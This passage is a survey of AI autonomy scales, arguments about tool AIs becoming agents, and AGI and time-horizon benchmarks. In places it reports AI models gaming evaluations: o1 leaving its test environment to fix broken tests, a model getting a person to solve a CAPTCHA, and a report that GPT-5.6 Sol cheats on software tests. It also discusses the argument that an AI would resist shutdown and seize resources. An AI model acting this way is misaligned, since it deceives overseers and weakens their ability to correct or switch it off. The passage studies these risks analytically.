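Engineers graded automation long before LLMs. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of companies' own agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy by the role AI plays in a person's work. The last column of the table shows the ability, on their separate scale of performance and generality, that they thought would probably make each level of autonomy practical.

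| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example | Ability probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1 | Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it | Summarizing documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
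| 3 | Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads; the person gives guidance or does smaller parts | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

Autonomy rises with ability in this table, but Morris and colleagues say that greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible and does not determine which level people use. They compare this to driving. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners, examiners and people who enjoy driving may need one that doesn't. Similarly, a developer could build an AGI and decide not to let it run autonomously, or allow it more autonomy for some tasks than for others.

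"Levels of AGI" is less convincing on how much ability autonomy requires. In 2023 it listed Level 5, full autonomy, as not yet available and estimated that it would require an AI at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults or better. That is reasonable for an assistant that people would trust with their affairs, but developers can build an agent that works unsupervised and does the job badly.

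### Autonomy as the role of the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead ask what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They illustrate each of their five levels with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

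| Level | Role of the user | What happens with the request | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on demand | Planning the work, and starting or approving each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | They edit a plan together and divide the work | Taking over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which literature to explore further | Giving detailed feedback and asking for changes |
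| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the data and the report's format, then asks for passwords and final approval | Approving consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report without asking anything | An emergency off switch |

The word "consultant" refers to the AI in Morris and colleagues' table, but to the user, whom the agent consults, in Feng and colleagues' table.

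Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools and its computer the same at all five levels, so only the design of the interaction changes. In real software, that change can be a single setting. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, examined AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, in which each agent has a setting for human input. The agent asks for input after every step if this is set to "always", and doesn't wait for a person once it has started if it is set to "never". An intermediate setting lets it continue until someone ends the run. Cihon and colleagues read the code of ten applications that used AutoGen and placed seven in the category where agents never consult the user.

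This sort of inspection can miss a lot. An application may have one agent that talks to the user and several others that the user never sees, so the presence of a person is weak evidence of how closely anyone is supervising. Cihon and colleagues also found it hard to rank an agent that asks for approval after several attempts at finding information against one that asks after every mouse click.

A chatbot belongs at Level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where they put ChatGPT's Canvas editor. A coding agent is usually at Level 3 or 4. As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues rated GitHub's Copilot agent at Level 3 and its rival Devin at Level 4. The agent that fixed the login bug would be at Level 4 if it stopped only for permission to run risky commands, and at Level 3 if it also asked which solution the programmer preferred. A superintelligent oracle, like a chatbot, would be at Level 1 because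 the user would still plan the work and take every action.

The superintelligence of popular imagination is harder to place on the scale. Level 5 is the closest match, but a Level 5 agent still works on a request from its user, and the user can switch it off. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. This can be another AI, so the person who set the original goal may be several steps away, but the agent still hasn't chosen its own project. The scale covers help and approval during a task, not training or upkeep. A system that chose its own goals, maintained its own hardware and had no off switch would be beyond Level 5.

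Level 5 doesn't require great intelligence, either. Feng and colleagues' examples include Voyager, an LLM agent from 2023 that plays the video game Minecraft. Morris and colleagues require more at their own top level, where an agent must act as people intend without continuous oversight and know when to consult them. An agent that could never ask a question would reach Level 5 but fall short of Morris and colleagues' top level.

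Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by running an agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it misses a chosen success rate, a person gives approvals, then advice, and then more hands-on help until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This is a sensible way to find out how much help an agent needs, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from ability, because a better model in the same software would pass with less help and so receive a higher level. The test measures how much autonomy an agent can handle, whereas AutoGen's setting determines how much it is given.

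### The pressure to take people out

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs limited to supporting people will be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than AIs that act for themselves. If so, developers who keep a person in charge of every action will lose customers to those who don't.

The efficiency part of this argument is strong. Grace notes that checking in with a very fast AI once a day might barely slow it, while approving each of its decisions could slow it enormously. For the machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, a one-minute wait for approval would equal about a week of a person's thinking time. She adds that even a modest oversight burden could make supervised AIs uncompetitive, especially if the main purpose of the oversight is to prevent unlikely disasters.

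People may also stop being useful as supervisors. Feng and colleagues suggest that when information is too complex for users to understand, their involvement could introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it. Grace writes that a genie that previews its plans may not know which details to point out if it has misunderstood what people value, and that a short summary of a complicated future will leave most details out. A superintelligence could thus formally depend on human approval that had almost no influence on what it did.

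These considerations give companies good reasons to move an agent from Level 2 to Level 4 or 5, but much weaker reasons to build one that chooses its own goals. A firm gains if an agent finishes the accounts without help, but gains nothing if the agent abandons them to pursue a goal of its own. Competition also works through people's decisions, which laws and customers can change. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) associates greater risk with each reduction in user input. Its recommendation makes sense only if developers can build capable systems without making them fully autonomous.

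### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Branwen's claim about intelligence is separate from his claim about efficiency. He argues that every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. A system that can act can choose which experiment to run next or which calculation is worth more time, while one that only receives data is limited to what somebody else collected.

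LLMs are evidence for both sides. They acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting existing text, without acting in the world, so a system can become quite general this way. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make them better at long problems and at using tools, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. Learning by acting therefore seems to help a great deal, but developers can choose the practice tasks and confine the actions to a closed environment. A model trained this way can still respond only when prompted.

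Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training itself to make this hard to maintain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's o1 model getting out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model thinking of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Both models were working on tasks people had given them, so the examples are weak evidence that capable models would start projects of their own, though they are good evidence that such models find subgoals nobody intended.

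An online post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about training. Suppose people ask an AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The AI is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work as an agent. This is plausible for a broad request, such as how to run a company more profitably. But somebody still has to accept the tool's recommendation. People could also ask for the best plan that leaves the AI out, although they might get a worse one.

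### Subgoals that favour independence

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win if someone switches it off, and it could probably win more often with more computing power. Omohundro argues that, unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. Bostrom argues more generally that staying in operation, thinking better and having more resources help with a very wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

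This argument goes further than the one about competition because it applies to upkeep as well as to help during a task. A system that depends on people for electricity can fail at its goal if they decide to cut it off, so it has a reason to secure its own supply, and greater ability would make it better at doing so.

The argument assumes that the system already has a goal and can act on it, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee. Bostrom himself holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, a superintelligence could aim to run the world, or only to answer the current question within a minute on the computer it already has.

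The goal also has to be one that extra resources would help achieve. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Such a system would correspond to Bostrom's genie, and it could ask the user about anything ambiguous before or during the task. It would gain much less from seizing a power station than an agent with an open-ended goal would. However, the limits are hard to write correctly. A robot told to win one game of chess could still raise its chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% by getting more computers, unless its instructions ruled that out. Instrumental subgoals are therefore a serious reason to expect an agent with open-ended goals to act independently, but a much weaker reason to expect this of a system that works on small, well-specified tasks.

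### Great ability without a single agent

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. His alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, some of which develop new services. A city planning a railway might use one service to propose routes, another to simulate the traffic and a third to estimate costs, and officials would choose among the results. Together, the services could eventually do anything a single general system could, but none of them would need long-term plans for the world.

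Drexler's picture is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence must be one independent mind, but it doesn't show that nobody would build such a mind. A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His approach also assumes that limited services can compete with a unified agent that doesn't need anyone to coordinate separate services. The industry has followed his picture only in part. Companies sell general models that can translate, write code and plan a railway, instead of a separate system for each, but customers mostly use these models for limited tasks.

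In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a single system that would be very capable but not an agent. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Its developers would train it to explain the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. Scientists could use it for research. It could also estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

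The proposal describes a way to build a highly capable system without aiming for autonomy. Whether it would work is an empirical question. It assumes that a system can become extremely good at explanation without learning by acting, which Branwen disputes, and that training won't produce hidden goals.

Yudkowsky's objection to oracles, which Grace quotes, also applies here. He argues that a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and find a good answer among an immense number of possible ones. He thinks people overlook this because answering a simple question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. He is right that answering hard questions takes a powerful search of some kind, but that search can end once the system finds the right answer. The objection would show that an oracle must act on its own only if the search also gave it a reason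 to influence the outside world, for example by acquiring more computers to check its answer.

Even a Scientist AI that worked as planned could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, have a program carry out the answer, and ask again with the results. So Bengio and colleagues' design would have to include controls on who can use the system and what software they can connect to it.

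## Tests of how wide a range of thinking models can do

Tests can measure part of the gap in ability between today's models and AGI or a superintelligence. Today's models get uneven results, which researchers often call "jagged". The same model may solve mathematics problems that almost no one can solve, yet be unable to recall a shopping list it was given the day before.

### A test battery modelled on human ones

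In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models against their definition of AGI, which covers ten areas worth ten percentage points each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
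| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall what someone discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
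| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, including all ten for storing memories. It lost at least 16 more because it had trouble with images, video and sound: six in vision, four in hearing, and six in working memory, where it got full marks for text but few for anything else. Another seven were lost for speed. GPT-5 read, wrote and calculated quickly but got nothing for reaction times or moving a pointer, partly because it was slow with images and sound.

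Someone who only exchanged text with GPT-5 would have noticed few of its weaknesses, apart from its poor memory and its tendency to make things up. GPT-5 scored zero out of four points for avoiding false statements. One example question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that there was no such campaign.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also relied on the old scores. Newer models would presumably do better, but nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for one. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Anyone could check this by grading a current model by hand, although two graders might reach somewhat different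 totals.

### Why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory

The memory tasks require a system to recall something from an earlier conversation, such as the ending of a novel draft the user showed it yesterday or a new balance-sheet format discussed earlier in the week. A model on its own keeps nothing between conversations, so it cannot recall the draft unless other software saves the text and supplies it again.

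Hendrycks and colleagues compare GPT-5's failure to form new memories after training to amnesia. The model could still score nine out of ten for general knowledge because training had stored those facts in its weights.

Developers mainly work around the problem by making the context window longer, having the model write notes that the harness keeps, or letting it search a database and add the results to the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that very long contexts are expensive to run, can overload the model's attention and won't be enough for work that takes days or weeks. They also say that searching a database retrieves facts but doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a small set of extra weights that keeps adjusting as the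 system works.

This criticism is too harsh for simple facts. If a harness saves a shopping list in a file and later adds it to the prompt, the user gets the right list. People use the model together with its harness, so it seems reasonable to give credit for the file. Skills are harder to save this way. A person can write a page of notes on how to negotiate with a difficult supplier, but reading it won't make someone else as good at it as the writer. The system also has to save the right things and find them again when they matter.

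ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) provides some evidence on how far models can improve without new weights. ByteDance Seed, a research group at the company behind TikTok, gave five models 134 real-world tasks and tracked their average score over 12 hours. The following curve fitted the results very closely:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

- $S(t)$ is the average score after $t$ hours.
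- $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time the model takes to reach half of that ceiling.
- $\beta$ controls the curve's shape.

The curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a ceiling of 55%, a halfway time of 0.8 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.93. This gives scores of about 30% after one hour, 48% after six and 51% after twelve.

ByteDance could not change Claude's weights, so the improvement must have come from text and files that built up during the run. But some of it may reflect extra working time rather than learning. A 12-hour run also can't show whether a model would do better on a similar job next month, as an employer would expect a person to.

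### Whether a single zero should matter so much

GPT-5's total of 57% is an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, so ten points for mathematics count as much as ten points for memory. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten percentage scores, penalizes weak areas more. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because one of its scores is 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean lets brilliance in one area make up for complete failure in another. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages:

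$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in area $i$, and $p$ determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, weak areas matter more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and at $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati doesn't choose a single value of $p$, but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

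$$\text{Coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.

The formula is undefined when a score is exactly 0 and $p$ is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. As a result, Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the exact value is 0. If the tiny number were ten thousand times smaller, the 16% would fall to about 6%. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice. It would be about 22% if GPT-5's zero were kept and the formula's value were set to 0 wherever $p$ is 0 or less.

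The coherence score is, however, very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest area. Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0 to 3 points out of 10. Using the published total of 57%, the averages would change as follows:

| Type of average | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 3 points for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic ($p = 1$) | 57% | 60% |
| Halfway to geometric ($p = 0.5$) | 49% | 57% |
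| Geometric ($p = 0$) | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic ($p = -1$) | 0% | 49% |

An increase of three points in one area would more than double the coherence score, to about 54%. Fourati takes this as a sign that fixing bottlenecks brings disproportionate gains, but it could equally mean that the measure exaggerates the difference between no ability and a little.

The case for penalizing imbalance is that human abilities depend on each other and that, in engineering, the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar comparison with an engine.

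The main objection is that a machine's abilities need not be as even as a person's. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to the research on *g*. Because people's abilities tend to go together, a very low score in one area is a warning sign in a person, but it need not be in a machine, whose developers can improve its mathematics without improving its hearing. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems at all.

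Both sides are right about some abilities. GPT-5 got no points for rhythm or musical judgement, which wouldn't affect its work on a tax return, but its lack of long-term memory would affect almost any job that lasts for months. A weakness matters when a task requires the missing ability and nothing can substitute for it, and averaging scores can't identify those cases.

The result also depends on how finely psychologists divide the mind. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each area, GPT-5's hearing score falls from about 60% to nearly 0, even though it got full marks for recognizing speech. Dividing an area into more parts makes a zero more likely. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside the coherence score. Publishing all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, seems even better because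 readers can see which abilities are missing.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 protocol would fix several weaknesses of the earlier battery. Evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each of ten mental faculties. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with a secondary education, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

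The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to report how uncertain each result is, since a model can answer the same question very differently on different attempts.

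Comparing systems with a real sample of adults is clearly better than comparing them with an imagined "well-educated adult", because it would show, for example, whether most people also fail a task that a model fails. The protocol is a good plan for making this comparison, but Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published results for any real system. The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which they were working with academics to fill.

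### What 2026 models score

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from separate benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores below are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with proposed tests of general intelligence.

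| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks in ordinary computer software | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional assignments | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions in many subjects | 57.2% |

The scores can't be compared directly. Astra's lower score on Humanity's Last Exam does not mean that it is worse at answering expert questions than at using a computer, because the exam may be harder. The percentages also don't show how well a person would do. Very few people could solve any of the FrontierMath problems, while many office workers could presumably do a good share of the computer tasks, given time.

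OSWorld 2.0 is the closest of these to ordinary office work. OpenAI reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. These times come from simulations, so real tasks could take more or less time.

Scores for long tasks depend heavily on whether unfinished work earns partial credit. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.6 points out of 100 on the 152 tasks in Agents' Last Exam but fully passed only 30.6% of them. If a full pass is worth 100 points, Sol earned about a third of the available points on the tasks it didn't pass. A person would have had to finish or correct more than two-thirds of the tasks, so the share fully passed is a better measure of how well the model can work without people than the average score.

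Consistency is another problem for unsupervised use. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same if the attempts were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be right on much more than 62.5% of individual attempts, but a company that relies on it every day needs the stricter measure.

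On Agents' Last Exam, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both comparisons allow partial credit, and the one with Claude is imprecise because Claude's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. Claude led its rivals in November with a score of 65 on a broader index that combines several tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

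Higher benchmark scores don't always make a model more useful, because a benchmark measures only what its designers chose to score. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter, that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways. He continued to use an older Claude model for most purposes. This is one experienced user's opinion.

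### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that develops the ARC tests based on Chollet's ideas, released it in March 2026. Players see a grid, take actions and watch what changes to work out what the objects do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels build on earlier ones, so players have to carry over what they have learned. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes this as continual learning. The games avoid language and cultural knowledge.

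Earlier ARC tests showed the test-taker a pattern and required an answer. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes them as tests of "passive" reasoning, whereas ARC-AGI-3 makes an agent find information by acting.

The first results on ARC-AGI-3 were very poor. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best result as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, both published on the same day.

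The harnesses differ in what they let the model keep between moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The rest of its reasoning disappears, so it may have to work out parts of the game again. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It returns Astra's earlier reasoning with each new request, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and shortens the history when it gets too long.

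ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before each reply:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its earlier reasoning available, Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting. Without it, more effort usually helped a great deal, although Astra did better at "none" than at "low". Much of the extra effort probably went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. The costs fit this explanation, since at maximum effort Astra cost about $26,000 to run in the Standard harness and $17,000 in the Provider Adapter.

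OpenAI had found the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning and shortened long histories. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in finding a better score, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

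ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the software its developer designed for it. The 99.9% score seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because the people who played the games did not lose their train of thought after every move. But the 62.7% score shows how badly a very capable model can do when it has to depend on its own notes.

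In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who completed it. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

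This result answers much of Chollet's older complaint that high scores reflect practice rather than learning, because Astra learned unfamiliar games with less practice at them than typical successful players needed. But his full measure would also account for what a system knew beforehand, and Astra's training included far more text and practice than any person could get through in a lifetime, an advantage that unfamiliar games limit but can't remove.

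Hendrycks and colleagues' battery includes this kind of abstract reasoning in an area where GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, so a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would add at most three points to its total of 57. ARC-AGI-3's games also have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most real projects. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The games came without instructions, so Astra had to discover each game's goal, but the designers had chosen that goal and built it into the game. Discovering what someone else wants is a different skill from choosing a project, though it is useful for an agent that works with little supervision.

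### Contamination, gaps and ceilings

A model can get a high score because its training data included the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes train on material very similar to a test. Private tests protect against this better than reworded questions do, but not completely. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores come from a "semi-private" set of games, and to test a company's model on hidden games, ARC Prize has to send the games to that company's computers. Developers can also train a model on the public games and others like them, which could make it very good at this type of puzzle without making it equally good at learning in general.

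AGI Society lists many proposed tests of general intelligence and finds that nobody has directly tried several of them on Astra. It also warns against combining the achievements of different models. A company's models might together show a wider range of ability than any one of them has. For example, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow in September, but an unreleased model produced it, and Astra only helped to check it.

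Even a broad set of tests has gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues left six physical or sensory abilities out of their ten areas, though these were on the list of human abilities they started with. Aguilera Briones points out that their definition doesn't make clear whether a system could qualify as AGI just by responding to prompts. One expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of what the word "general" means.

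Most of these tests are also poor at measuring anything far beyond human ability, so a superintelligence and a much weaker system could both get full marks on all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery gives no extra credit for being better than a well-educated adult. In Google DeepMind's protocol, a system slightly better than everyone in the sample and one a thousand times better would both be rated as outperforming 100% of the sample. FrontierMath is hard enough to separate models from most mathematicians, but with a model already scoring 98%, it has almost no room left to separate better models.

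Problems that nobody has solved don't have this ceiling. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. This kind of evidence works best in mathematics, where people can check a proof that they couldn't have found. A superhuman plan for reforming a country's pensions would be much harder to judge, since its results might take decades to appear and experts might wrongly reject its best parts.

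## Controlled trials of models working without help or without a task

Solving an open problem in mathematics demonstrates a model's ability, but not how much people helped. Researchers can test the need for human input by removing some of it. In most of these trials, a person writes a task, starts an agent and leaves it alone until it stops. In a few, the agent runs without help or a task. None of the trials removes training or upkeep.

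### How METR measures unaided work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs the best-known trials of unaided work. It reports the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to translate into practical terms. METR's companion post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives another reason, which is that agents at the time often had the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

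METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task would count as two hours long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

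METR then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens. Software scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, which is equivalent to this formula:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

- $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
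- $P(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes it.
- $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives exactly one half when $t = h$.
- $b$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose $h$ is four hours and $b$ is 1. The agent would have an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, a 50% chance at a four-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon would be one hour.

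METR says explicitly that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may never have worked for 16 hours. A weak agent left running in a loop for a week might still have a horizon of a few minutes. Doing a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems don't depend on each other.

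### Horizons up to 2026

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of several models. The last row of the table comes from a test METR added in May.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
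| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so the values on its tracker now differ somewhat from the January ones, but the differences are small compared with the growth. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. On the enlarged suite, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The old suite gave 109 days from 2024, which shows how much the rate depends on the choice of tasks.

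The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are as long as 16 hours. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The result for Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence that the model exceeded the range the test can measure reliably, but it doesn't establish by how much.

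Equal multiples on this scale may not be equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that has just learned to do three-minute tasks is therefore almost ready for 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. GPT-4's time horizon was at the lower end of that flat range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond it, so the growth between them looks more impressive than it was. This objection applies less to the later growth, from one hour upwards.

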